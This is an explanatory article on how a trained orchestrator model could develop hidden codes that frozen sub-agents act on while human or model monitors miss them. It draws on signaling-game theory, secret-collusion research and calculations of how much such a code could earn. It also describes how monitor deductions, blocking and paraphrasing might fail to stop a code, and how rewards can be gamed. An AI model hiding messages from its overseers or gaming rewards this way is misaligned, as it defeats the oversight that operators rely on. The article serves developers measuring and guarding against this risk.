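# Emergent covert signaling between a trained policy and a fixed receiver model

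## A trained sender, a fixed receiver and an observer

Emergent covert signaling occurs when a hidden code appears during training in the messages that one AI model writes to another. It involves three parties. The *sender* writes the messages and is the only party that training changes. The *receiver* is a language model that reads the messages and acts on them. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a text, are fixed. The *observer*, a person or another model, reads the same messages, usually to check that nothing improper passes between the other two. The concern is that the sender may come to put information into its messages that the receiver acts on and the observer overlooks, although nobody designed it to do so.

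In a common kind of AI product, a user asks an assistant to do a task such as comparing forty suppliers. A coordinating model, or *orchestrator*, divides the task and writes an instruction for each part. It sends these instructions to *sub-agents*, language models that search, calculate and report back. To improve the orchestrator's delegation, the developer scores the finished comparison and trains the orchestrator on the score, but leaves the sub-agents unchanged. The orchestrator is then a trained sender and the sub-agents are fixed receivers. The observer, if there is one, is whoever reads the log of instructions.

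### Training the coordinator alone

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi assistant, trained its K2.5 model in this way. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainable orchestrator and frozen sub-agents, which run from checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through its development. Moonshot froze the sub-agents partly because a single score for the final answer doesn't show which of them did their part well, so it is a poor guide for correcting many models at once. Training them together also tends to be unstable. Freezing the sub-agents lets the orchestrator's training treat their outputs as observations, like pages returned by a web search. Moonshot offers the result to Kimi users as Agent Swarm, a beta feature that can run up to 100 sub-agents on one task.

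*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, calls training only the orchestrator "cheapest and the most common in practice". The survey rests on 84 hand-picked entries, and Zhang warns against reading its counts as figures for the whole field, so "most common" is only an informed judgement. The alternatives take more work, since joint training of orchestrator and sub-agents needs extra machinery to stay stable, and separate training of each against a central critic takes the most engineering.

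Zhang puts only the "first stage" of Kimi's training in the frozen group, but the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes the sub-agents as frozen throughout. Their size changes partway through training, when larger sub-agents replace the small ones the orchestrator started with. A hidden code that worked only on the small sub-agents would then stop earning reward.

### Reward for effect

In reinforcement learning, or training on a reward, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, which here is the sender.

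The Conductor, an orchestrator from the company Sakana AI, shows the arithmetic. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a small model of 7 billion parameters to write plain-language instructions for much larger ones, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which they did not train. The Conductor's reward is 0 if a program cannot parse its plan, 0.5 if the plan runs but ends in a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. For each problem it writes a group of plans, and the algorithm turns each plan's reward *r* into an advantage *A*:

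*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the sender writes four plans that all run, but only one leads to the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.625. The successful plan gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training then makes all of the successful plan's text more probable, including any wording that had nothing to do with the success.

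The calculation does not account for what an instruction means, so an instruction earns the same credit whether it helps by explaining the problem well or because some turn of phrase triggers better work in the receiver. Nielsen and colleagues also left out a common penalty for drifting from the starting model's way of writing, which would have limited odd phrasing to some degree. The behaviors they describe as emerging are nevertheless ordinary good management: planning steps, targeted instructions and requests for verification. This is not evidence for or against a hidden code, since the reward included no observer to look for one.

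Moonshot's reward adds two bonuses to a score for the final outcome, one for launching sub-agents and one for subtasks that finish. The weights on both bonuses shrink to zero during training, so this reward also ends up depending only on the outcome. The finishing bonus guards against what Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many sub-agents without dividing the task in any useful way. An orchestrator that does this earns reward for behavior its designers did not want, and so would one that used a hidden code, though the code would be harder to see in a log.

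Most training of this sort also assigns credit coarsely. In Zhang's pool, only two entries attach credit or a training signal to single messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened had the message been different. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes part of the way toward such an estimate. It trains an orchestrator whose executors "remain frozen and are treated as part of the execution environment", and it compares alternative plans that branch from the same history, so a difference in outcome is easier to attribute to the plan. Its other rewards concern cost and whether a plan is well formed and executable. Again, no observer takes part. The sharper comparison should help the orchestrator learn good delegation faster, and presumably also any covert feature that happened to work.

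### What counts as a hidden code

A hidden code exists when the sender's messages vary with private information, the receiver's actions follow that variation, and the observer does not notice it. Private information is anything the sender knows and the receiver has not learned by other means. For example, an orchestrator may have seen the tests that will grade a piece of software but may not share them. There is a hidden code if its instructions vary systematically with the tests, the sub-agent's programs vary to match, and a person reading the log sees only ordinary instructions.

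Each condition excludes something easily mistaken for a code. Wording that makes a sub-agent work better on every task influences the receiver, but it carries no private information because it doesn't vary with what the sender knows. If the sender's style varies with what it knows but the receiver's behavior doesn't change in response, the sender is only leaking information. An instruction that openly states the private fact is an ordinary message, though perhaps a forbidden one.

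*DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of open influence. It trained only the main agent and kept the sub-agents fixed, although the training used example workflows from a teacher model rather than a reward. A language model then judged the examples for defects, including instructions that presented unsupported claims as established facts and instructions that steered a checking sub-agent toward an expected answer. The second round of training used 712 examples selected from 2,257. It is a problem when the main agent tells a checker what to conclude, but this influence was visible in the text, since the judge had to support every complaint with matching excerpts from the workflow.

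Because the receiver's acts must change, an observer who cannot read the code can still watch for its effects. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that hidden messages are a means to an end, so their value must eventually show in what the receiver does. Their framework assumes a sender, a receiver and an auditor, and it applies whether or not anyone trained the sender.

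*Steganography* is the older word for hiding information in an ordinary-looking message, the *cover text*, so that its presence goes unnoticed. The classical definition requires the altered text to be statistically indistinguishable from innocent text. Anwar and colleagues point out that this depends on knowing the distribution of innocent text, which nobody knows for the reasoning that language models write. Here, a code counts as hidden if the observer misses it. A careful reviewer can therefore find a code that a hurried one misses in the same messages, so any report that a system is free of codes should specify who checked.

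The three roles come from cryptography. In the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984, two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this on condition that he can read every message and that the messages look innocuous. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they must hide their plans in these messages through what Simmons called a subliminal channel. The warden may also alter or forge messages, so the prisoners insist on being able to authenticate what they receive. The warden is the observer, and a *monitor* when he can flag or block a message. An important difference from an orchestrator and its sub-agents is that both prisoners want to escape and both can work on the code.

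### Whether a frozen model can collude

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) applied the prisoners' problem to language models. They define collusion as agents coordinating their actions in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. Collusion is secret when the agents use steganography to hide the true nature of their interactions from oversight.

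Secret collusion can arise without any intent to deceive. Motwani and colleagues write an agent's objective as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the main goal, such as the return on a portfolio, and *h* covers conditions on how the agent reaches it, such as not committing fraud. Suppose collusion, whether secret or open, raises *g*, and detection lowers *h*. Secret collusion then raises *g* without lowering *h*, so it scores higher than both regular behaviour and open collusion. They also rank open collusion below regular behaviour, which requires the further assumption that the drop in *h* exceeds the gain in *g*, but the incentive for secrecy does not depend on that assumption. *Steganography in Large Language Models* gives an early demonstration that optimisation pressure can indirectly produce steganographic collusion.

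The argument is weaker than it looks when applied to the orchestrators above, because their published rewards don't penalize suspicious instructions. The sender loses no reward by using plain language, which is normally the easiest way to get something across to a language model. The incentive to hide appears when a developer adds a monitor's verdict to the reward, as a careful developer might naturally do. Without a monitor, a code could still form by accident from some feature of phrasing that affects the receiver but that human readers don't usually notice.

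Motwani and colleagues treat regular behaviour, collusion and secret collusion as strategies that agents follow together. To set up a covert channel, the sender and receiver must settle on the same way of encoding and decoding without discussing it. A frozen receiver cannot adjust its weights to help reach that agreement, so it is unclear in what sense it can collude.

One possibility is that the sender exploits the receiver without the receiver colluding. The receiver already responds to certain features of text in certain ways because of how its developers trained it, and the sender finds by trial which features bring reward. The decoding half of the code was therefore in the receiver's weights before the sender's training began.

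Coordination is harder for the receiver, which has to work out the code. It can do so with fixed weights, because language models change their behaviour in response to earlier text in their input, an ability known as *in-context learning*. A receiver that sees past messages with their outcomes may learn what a feature of the messages stands for. It may also guess the meaning without any history. Motwani and colleagues mention focal points, choices that stand out to both sides because they share background knowledge. Kimi's sub-agents, which come from checkpoints of the model that Moonshot was training, share a great deal of background with their orchestrator.

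The scope for coordination depends on what the receiver remembers. *DynaFlow*'s sub-agents see only the instructions and inputs that the main agent's program gives them. In the Conductor's workflows, which had at most five steps in the main experiments, the trained sender decides which earlier instructions and answers each worker sees, so it controls the fixed receiver's memory. A receiver that starts every job with an empty context has no record to learn from. If a code works on such a receiver from the first message, it relies either on responses the receiver already had or on a lucky guess at a focal point, and wiping the receiver's memory will not remove the code.

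"Collusion" describes coordination well but fits exploitation poorly, because in exploitation only one side adapts. The observer is equally misled in both. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue that individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems, and that coordination can look just like benign interaction even to someone who sees every message. The paper surveys threats, many of them not yet widely observed, and does not report an experiment. It is still directly relevant to the frozen receiver, which may have passed every safety test its developer ran, though those tests could not have included messages from a sender that did not yet exist.

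### Passing a message and reasoning in code

A model can also write text that others cannot follow as a scratchpad for its own use. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* separates passing encoded messages from performing encoded reasoning. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish three behaviors. In steganographic messaging, the model hides a value it already knows inside innocuous text. In *encoded reasoning*, it works through a problem step by step in an illegible format and does not try to make the text look innocuous. Steganographic reasoning combines the two, with the model carrying out the computation inside text that appears to be about something else. In their reinforcement-learning runs, they trained the sender and used GPT-5-mini as the monitor, with no separate fixed receiver.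 A program decoded the sender's text, or, where the sender had designed its own scheme, the same model decoded it in a fresh context.

The terminology is not settled. Anwar and colleagues treat "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning as synonyms, so a result under either name may concern text that is hidden or text that is merely unreadable. Schulz and colleagues found that models learn covert messaging much more easily than steganographic reasoning, so evidence that a model cannot reason covertly is only weak evidence that it cannot send covert messages. For example, an orchestrator that already knows the forbidden fact does not need to compute anything covertly. It only needs to phrase its instruction in a way that the sub-agent will respond to.

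## Calculating what a hidden code could earn

An orchestrator that varies its phrasing according to what it privately knows can earn extra reward only if the fixed sub-agent responds differently to different phrasings. A developer can calculate an upper limit on that extra reward by recording how the sub-agent responds to messages. The method comes from a game theory model of how signals acquire meaning.

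### Signals that start without meaning

The philosopher David Lewis described the model in his 1969 book *Convention*. The world is in one of several states. A sender sees the state and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not, so they want the same thing. The signals have no meaning at the outset.

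*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) gives an example with three states. The sender uses signal 3 in state 1, signal 2 in state 2 and signal 1 in state 3, and the receiver responds to each signal with the act that suits the corresponding state. Lewis called such a perfect match a *signaling system*. If the sender and receiver both reassign the signals to states in the same way, the result is another system that works just as well. There are therefore six signaling systems for three states and three signals, and *n*! for *n* states and *n* signals.

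The players can also get stuck. In a *pooling* equilibrium, the sender sends the same signal in every state and the receiver always chooses the act that suits the most likely state. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the signal carries no information and the receiver would ignore it if it did. In *partial pooling*, the sender gives state 1 its own signal but uses one signal for both states 2 and 3, so the receiver has to guess between them. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) works out every equilibrium of the game with three equally likely states and finds that the players earn an average of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. They earn 1 only in signaling systems.

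Two players who both learn by trial and error often miss the best outcome. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, reviews a standard model in which the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls whose colors stand for signals. The sender draws a ball to choose its signal and adds another of that color if the receiver gets the state right. The receiver does the same with an urn for each signal. This kind of learning often settles into partial pooling, except in the simplest game, which has two equally likely states. Shearer proves that a different rule, in which the players consider their options one at a time in a fixed order, always arrives at a signaling system. In all these models, both players adapt and no third party observes the signals.

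Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, dropped the assumption that the players want the same thing. In their model, messages don't directly affect either player's payoff, so economists call this kind of communication *cheap talk*. The state is a point on a scale, and in equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval the point lies in. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to name it exactly, the sender wants the receiver's answer to be 1/20 too high, and each loses the square of the distance between the answer and the one they wanted. The sender can then credibly distinguish at most three intervals, with boundaries at 2/15 and 7/15. Crawford and Sobel found that talk is more informative when the players' preferences are closer, provided that the players settle on the most informative equilibrium.

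An orchestrator and its sub-agents seem to have closely aligned preferences, since the orchestrator is rewarded when they do the job well. But in Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows what the sender wants and discounts its messages accordingly. A frozen language model may discount some messages, but it does not discount them more as the sender is trained.

The 2020 paper *Shannon meets Myerson* deals with a receiver whose rule is set in advance. In one example, a naive receiver takes every symbol at face value, so a sender that wants 0 to pass for 1 reports 1. The sender has more than one best strategy against this receiver, and how much the receiver learns depends on which one the sender uses. If the receiver instead deliberately misreads one symbol, the sender has only one best strategy. A developer has a similar advantage when choosing which model to freeze, but only before the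 sender's training starts.

### What the sender faces when the receiver is fixed

If the receiver's weights are fixed and it starts each job with the same context, the sender and receiver cannot reach a convention by adjusting to each other. The receiver's behavior can be written as a fixed table of probabilities *r*(*s*|*m*), the chance that it picks state *s* after message *m*. Training can change which messages the sender sends, but not these probabilities.

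*Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) starts from a comparable point, representing an existing language as the receiver's nonstrategic reading of messages. It then follows a series of best replies until the players reach an equilibrium. With a frozen receiver, the series ends after the sender's first reply.

A fixed receiver makes the sender's problem much easier than Lewis's. Skyrms describes a translator between a sender and a receiver who use different codes. If both codes are already in place, one of the translator's strategies always succeeds, while the others succeed half the time or never, and evolution eliminates them. If all three have to develop their codes together, the process is very slow in simulations. A trained sender facing a fixed receiver is closer to the translator, since the receiver's half of the code already exists.

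*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how well a code works between a pair of language models. Both models' weights stayed fixed throughout its experiments. Both models normally had memory of earlier rounds, and in some experiments a monitor screened the messages.

Suppose there are *K* equally likely states, and write *q*(*m*|*s*) for the chance that the sender writes message *m* in state *s*. The *decoded accuracy* is how often the actual receiver recovers the state:

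*J* = (1/*K*) Σₛ Σₘ *q*(*m*|*s*) *r*(*s*|*m*)

For each state, one multiplies the chance of each message by the chance that the receiver reads it correctly, adds up the products, and then averages over the states. The *available accuracy* is how often an ideal reader who knew the sender's habits would recover the state:

*V* = (1/*K*) Σₘ maxₛ *q*(*m*|*s*)

After each message, this reader names the state in which the sender is most likely to write that message. *V* is never lower than *J*, because the probabilities the receiver assigns to the states after each message add up to 1, and the receiver would score highest by assigning all of that probability to the state this reader names.

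Dineen and colleagues showed that *J* can be 0 even when *V* is 1. They fixed the sender to a one-to-one match between four private values and four sentences about the weather, so an ideal reader would make no mistakes and *V* was 1. Models asked beforehand to pair the values with the sentences favored an order running from clear skies to thunderstorms. When the sender followed this order, a fresh receiver identified every value, so *J* was 1. When the researchers reassigned the sentences to conflict with this order, the receiver got every value wrong, so *J* was 0. The test openly allowed signaling and had no monitor.

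### The sender's ceiling

The most that any sender could achieve against a given table follows from the formula for *J*. For a single state *s*, the sum over messages is a weighted average of the entries *r*(*s*|*m*), with weights that the sender chooses. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, and the sender reaches that entry by always writing the corresponding message. Doing this for every state gives the sender's ceiling:

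*C* = (1/*K*) Σₛ maxₘ *r*(*s*|*m*)

*Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* takes the general rule from earlier work by Christina Pawlowitsch. When a fixed strategy is written as a table, the best possible payoff against it is the sum of the largest entry in each column, divided by the number of states. This gives *V* for the sender's table and *C* for the receiver's. The ceiling *C* depends only on the receiver, so a developer can estimate it before training any sender.

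The ceiling is at least 1/*K*, which is what guessing earns, and it is higher whenever the receiver's choices differ at all between messages, because an informed sender can exploit the difference. Almost no language model will respond identically to every phrasing, so the useful question is how far the ceiling is above chance.

A fixed receiver can also keep the sender at partial pooling permanently. Suppose a developer froze the receiver from Skyrms's partial-pooling example, which answers signal 3 with act 1 and the other two signals with act 3. No signal produces act 2, so the ceiling is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 2/3. In state 2 the sender earns nothing whatever it sends. If it happens to send signal 2 only in that state, an ideal reader can identify every state and *V* is 1, but *J* remains 2/3 because the sender earns no reward for the extra information it leaks.

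Experiments on invented languages usually train both sides, but here the receiver is fixed. The 2022 paper *Emergent Communication* analyzes a game in which a listener learns to reconstruct what a speaker has seen. It shows that if the listener were always the best possible one for its speaker, the speaker's task would reduce to making its messages as informative as possible. That would normally push *V* up. Training against a fixed receiver rewards a sender only for differences the receiver responds to, so it doesn't encourage more informative messages than that.

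### An example with three messages

The numbers in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is not from a published study. An orchestrator observes which of two equally likely states holds and can phrase an instruction in three ways. A fixed sub-agent responds as follows.

| Message | Chance the receiver picks state 1 | Chance it picks state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
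| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The sender does best by sending message 1 in state 1 and message 3 in state 2. The ceiling is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A sender that follows this rule uses a different message in each state, so *V* is 1. An observer who learned the rule would therefore decode the messages more accurately than the sub-agent does.

With only two states, the ceiling is 0.5 plus half the gap between the receiver's highest and lowest chance of picking state 1, here 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.85. A developer therefore needs to find only the two phrasings that produce those chances.

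Now suppose an observer finds message 1 suspicious, and the developer deducts 0.5 from the reward whenever the sender uses it. In state 1, message 1 is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for message 2, so the sender switches to message 2. It keeps message 3 in state 2, and *J* falls to (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65.

| | *J* | *V* | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduction | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
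| Deduction, sender keeps message 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Deduction, sender switches to message 2 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |

The deduction removes more than half of the code's advantage over guessing, but the sender's message still reveals the state completely, and anyone who later learned the sender's habits could read the old logs without error. A deduction below 0.4 would have changed nothing, because message 1 would have remained the better choice in state 1. Skyrms finds a similar threshold in Lewis's game with two equally likely states when one signal carries a penalty. The players can maintain a signaling system while the penalty is small, but beyond a certain point the sender does better never to use that signal.

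Unlike a deduction, blocking reduces a message's expected reward proportionally. If the monitor stops message 1 with probability *b* and a blocked message earns nothing, message 1 earns an average of 0.9 × (1 − *b*) in state 1. The sender stops using it once *b* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. A paraphraser would change the entries in the table instead of the deduction for sending a message.

For any set of deductions *c*(*m*), the most the sender can earn is (1/*K*) Σₛ maxₘ [*r*(*s*|*m*) − *c*(*m*)]. If the table contains a message that openly states the private fact, this maximum will be close to 1, but it will only measure how well the receiver understands plain language. To estimate what a *hidden* code could earn, the table should contain only messages that the observer would let through without recognizing a code.

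States are seldom equally likely in practice, which changes how much a code can add. If state 1 holds 80% of the time, a sender that always writes message 1 gets a correct answer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, without conveying any information. The best code reaches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88, a gain of only 0.14, compared with 0.35 when the states are equally likely. The baseline should be the best single message, so that the benefit of a phrasing that helps on every task is not credited to a code.

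The ceiling is also easy to overestimate, because it is built from the largest entries in a table, and when the entries are estimates, the largest ones tend to be too high. For example, if a receiver ignores its messages and picks each of two states half the time, and 100 messages are tested 20 times each, the most successful message for each state will look right about 77% of the time by luck. The estimated ceiling will then be about 0.77, when the true value is 0.5. Choosing the best messages from one set of trials and measuring them again on fresh trials corrects this error. Testing only a small sample of messages causes the opposite error, since the sample may miss the phrasing that works best, so even a careful estimate is only a lower bound on the true ceiling.

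If no two messages in a log are identical, each message appears in only one state, so computing *V* directly from the log gives 1 for any sender, even one with no information about the state. *V* becomes informative only after someone has grouped the messages by shared features and tested the grouping on messages not used to create it.

### Talking to two audiences

The deduction in the example was a fixed number. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), the penalty comes from a second listener's reaction. The sender knows which of two states holds and speaks to two audiences, each of which then picks one of two actions. In state *i*, the sender gets *v*ᵢ if the first audience picks the action that fits the state, and *w*ᵢ if the second does. Either number may be negative. Actions that don't fit the state bring the sender nothing.

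In private, the sender can credibly reveal the state to the first audience if neither *v*₁ nor *v*₂ is negative, and to the second if neither *w*₁ nor *w*₂ is. In public, both audiences hear the same claim, so the sender can credibly reveal the state if neither *v*₁ + *w*₁ nor *v*₂ + *w*₂ is negative. If either sum is negative, the sender would rather mislead both audiences than inform both in the corresponding state, so neither audience has reason to believe the claim.

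A second audience can help or harm honest communication. In what Farrell and Gibbons call *one-sided discipline*, the sender's stake in being honest with one audience makes its public statements credible to the other. In *mutual discipline*, the sender could convince neither audience alone but can convince both together. For example, a firm wants a high credit rating and low wage demands, so it would like bond-raters to think it rich and its union to think it poor. These opposite temptations can keep its public statements honest. In *subversion*, a conversation that would have been honest in private breaks down because someone else is listening.

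Subversion is the case that bears on hidden codes. Suppose the first audience is the fixed receiver and the second is an observer. In both states, the sender gains 0.4 when the receiver acts on the truth and loses 0.5 when the observer learns it. Revealing the state publicly leaves the sender 0.1 worse off, so open communication fails. If the sender had a code that only the receiver could read, the observer's reaction would no longer depend on the state, and the sender would gain by revealing it. A penalty for open disclosure can therefore stop open communication without removing the incentive to use a code. The deduction in the three-message example weakened the code because it applied to the code's own wording.

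Farrell and Gibbons's model fits this setting imperfectly. Both of its audiences understand every message and respond rationally, whereas a frozen receiver's responses are fixed by its earlier training. The second audience's payoff also depends on the state itself, while a monitor's may depend more on whether a covert channel exists. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested such games in a laboratory with human participants and found that adding an audience changed communication between the sender and the original receiver. They did not train any models.

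### When covert signals beat open ones

The cognitive scientist Paul Smaldino and colleagues developed a theory of when people signal their identity covertly, so that others like them notice and outsiders do not. In *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, Smaldino and Turner (2020) argue that covert signaling is favored when being discovered as different is harmful, people have limited choice over whom they deal with, and signalers are generous toward strangers. They also expect it to be more common in minorities whose members cannot easily recognize one another. The condition about limited choice fits an orchestrator whose instructions are all logged, because the orchestrator cannot choose who reads them.

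van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, turned the theory into a formula for the audience of a post on social media. A share *d* of the audience belongs to the outgroup. Each ingroup member who notices the signal brings the author a benefit *b*, and each outgroup member who notices it imposes a cost *c*. Everyone notices an overt signal with probability *R*. A covert signal reaches ingroup members with a lower probability, *p*, and outgroup members with a lower one still, *o*. Setting the two expected payoffs against each other, the covert signal pays better when

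(*R* − *o*) *d* *c* > (*R* − *p*) (1 − *d*) *b*

The left side is the punishment the author avoids by being covert, and the right side is the approval the author gives up. From their data, van der Does and colleagues estimated *R* at 0.8, *p* at 0.6 and *o* at 0.5. With *b* and *c* both equal to 1, covert signals are the better choice once outsiders make up more than 40% of the audience. If *c* is halved, the threshold rises to 57%. Earlier versions of the theory assumed that outsiders never notice a covert signal, which would lower the threshold to 20% when *c* is 1.

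With one receiver and one monitor, *d* is one half, and the sender gains whenever the penalty avoided is larger than the benefit lost. In the three-message example, the orchestrator gave up 0.4 in accuracy to avoid a deduction of 0.5.

The researchers also tested the theory on 481 people, who chose political tweets to share with audiences of ten. As the number of opponents in the audience rose from one to nine, participants shared about 0.7 more covert tweets per round on average, but about 5 fewer tweets in total. Doubling the cost of a dislike had no clear effect, perhaps because it put only 20 cents more at stake. Participants got no feedback between rounds, so they must have anticipated their audience's reactions, whereas a sender in training has to discover the receiver's reactions by trial.

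### Receiver memory and the search for a code

The calculations so far treat each message in isolation. A receiver that keeps earlier messages in its context may respond differently to the hundredth message than to the first, so its table would change as messages accumulate. A ceiling measured on a receiver with an empty context may then be too low.

The ceiling also assumes that the sender already knows the table. In training, the sender has to try a phrasing before it can earn reward for it. A standard equation from evolutionary theory, which Skyrms notes is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning, gives a rough idea of how the search proceeds. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how common it already is and to how far it outperforms the average. Let *x* be the share of attempts in state 1 that use message 1, and suppose that the remaining attempts use message 2. Then

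d*x*/d*t* = *x* (1 − *x*) (0.9 − 0.5)

If the sender starts by using message 1 in one of every thousand attempts, it takes about 17 units of time to reach half of all attempts. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about 35 units, which is only about twice as long even though the message is initially a thousand times rarer.

The equation describes an average over endless attempts, but training takes a limited number of samples. In 10,000 attempts, a sender will almost certainly try a phrasing that it uses once in a thousand, but it has only about a 1% chance of trying one that it uses once in a million. A phrasing it never tries earns no reward, so training may settle on a weaker code made of more common phrasings instead of the code with the highest *J*.

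The number of attempts depends on what counts as the same phrasing. Exact wordings almost never recur in free text. Dineen and colleagues calculated how accurate a receiver would be if it learned the meaning of each message separately from feedback, with four private values to tell apart. After 24 rounds it would be right 98.75% of the time if there were four messages, but 25% of the time, no better than guessing, if there were a trillion equally likely ones. A sender that treated every wording as unrelated would have the same difficulty. A code in ordinary text therefore has to use features that many messages share, such as a tone or a habitual word order. The most likely candidates are features that sometimes appear in the sender's writing before training and that the receiver already responds to.

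## Checking what the receiver already responds to

If a sub-agent has fixed weights and no memory of earlier jobs, an orchestrator can influence it only by triggering responses it already has. A developer can look for those responses before training any orchestrator. The main things to check are whether the sub-agent responds to wording in ways a person would not expect, how well it reads patterns hidden in a text, and how closely it is related to the orchestrator.

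### Preferences that come before the signal

The biology paper *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* distinguishes two ways a new signal can become established. In a *receiver-first* mechanism, receivers already prefer a variant that no animal yet produces. In a *signal-first* mechanism, the signal changes and the receivers' responses follow. A frozen receiver without memory allows only the receiver-first mechanism, because its responses cannot change to follow the signal.

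In 1994 the biologists Enquist and Arak published what looks like a computer model of that route. Small neural networks served as receivers and colored patterns as signals. Selection kept the networks that best distinguished the signal from other patterns, whatever its position or orientation, and the signals that the networks recognized most reliably. Bright, symmetrical patterns emerged. Enquist and Arak concluded that any visual system that has to recognize objects from many angles will have a hidden preference for symmetry, which signals evolve to exploit.

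Those receivers, however, were networks that evolved alongside the signals. Bullock and Cliff rebuilt the model in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*. The program tried a batch of mutant networks against the current signal, then a batch of mutant signals against the current network, and so on. No third party watched, and the signal carried no private information because it only had to be recognizable. The model is therefore a looser precedent for a frozen language model than the phrase "hidden preference" suggests.

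The preference for symmetry also depended on the test conditions. The original model rotated its patterns only in quarter turns, which favors any pattern that looks the same after a quarter turn. When Bullock and Cliff used steps of 22.5 degrees instead, the signals evolved toward a single bold color, even if they started out perfectly symmetrical. The networks favored uniform patterns, which are also symmetrical. A developer who probes a language model with a narrow set of messages could similarly attribute a response to the wrong feature.

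The result closest to the case of a frozen receiver concerns color. In *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, a longer version of the work, Bullock and Cliff (1996) describe runs in which the signal began as one solid color, such as green, and ended as another, such as blue. They trace the final color to the network's random initial makeup, so no theory of vision would have predicted it. A language model's quirks may be just as arbitrary, which is a reason to measure them rather than try to predict them.

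### Responses to text that people cannot read

*RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was an early experiment with a trained sender and a fixed language-model receiver. The researchers trained a small layer added inside an otherwise frozen model to write prompts for other models, whose weights did not change. Each prompt was two or five *tokens* long, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The reward was the fixed model's success at a task, such as judging whether a film review was positive. No observer read the prompts, and the standard reward did not penalize strange text.

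The five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy across seven classification tasks, compared with 68.6% for human-written prompts. Many of the best prompts were gibberish made up of unrelated words and punctuation. A receiver's response to a text therefore doesn't have to match the meaning a person would find in it.

Deng and colleagues also foresaw that if the reward is simply the receiver's confidence in the correct label, the policy may find a prompt that pushes the receiver toward one label whatever the review says. To discourage this, they added a large bonus for each correct answer. Such a prompt is a crude trigger, and a reward based on a receiver's output could encourage subtler ones too.

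A search algorithm can find unreadable prompts without any trained sender. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an ordinary prompt *p*, collected 100 outputs that a fixed model produced from it, and searched for another string of tokens, *p*′, that made the same outputs as likely as possible. Again, nobody played the observer. They measured the difference between the two prompts as

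*D* = average of [log *P*(output|*p*) − log *P*(output|*p*′)]

where the average runs over outputs produced from *p*. *D* is zero only if both prompts lead to the same outputs with the same probabilities. In one example, the garbled prompt scored 4.3, while a readable prompt that GPT-4 had reconstructed from the outputs scored 14.0. Across 100 prompts, the most successful kind of search beat GPT-4's reconstruction about 92% of the time.

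A developer can use *D* to show that a pair of phrasings would be of little use as a code. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the receiver takes any given action differs between two messages by at most √(*D*/2), if *D* uses natural logarithms. If two phrasings of an instruction have a *D* of 0.02, the receiver's chance of making any particular choice differs by at most 0.1. With two equally likely states, a code that uses only those two phrasings can reach a decoded accuracy of at most 0.5 + 0.1/2 = 0.55. A large *D* does not prove that a pair would make a useful code, because two answers may be worded differently and still earn the same reward. The calculation also requires the receiver's output probabilities, which a company may not have for a model it rents.

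The garbled prompts often worked on models they were not made for. Melamed and colleagues took 100 prompts made for the open model Vicuna-7B, gave them to other models, and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt. GPT-4 gave its top rating to 71 of Vicuna's own responses, 75 of Gemini Pro's, 62 of its own and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Some of this success may come from the models reading the prompts as ordinary text, since the search started from GPT-4's readable reconstructions and several of the garbled prompts in the paper still contain words that reveal the topic.

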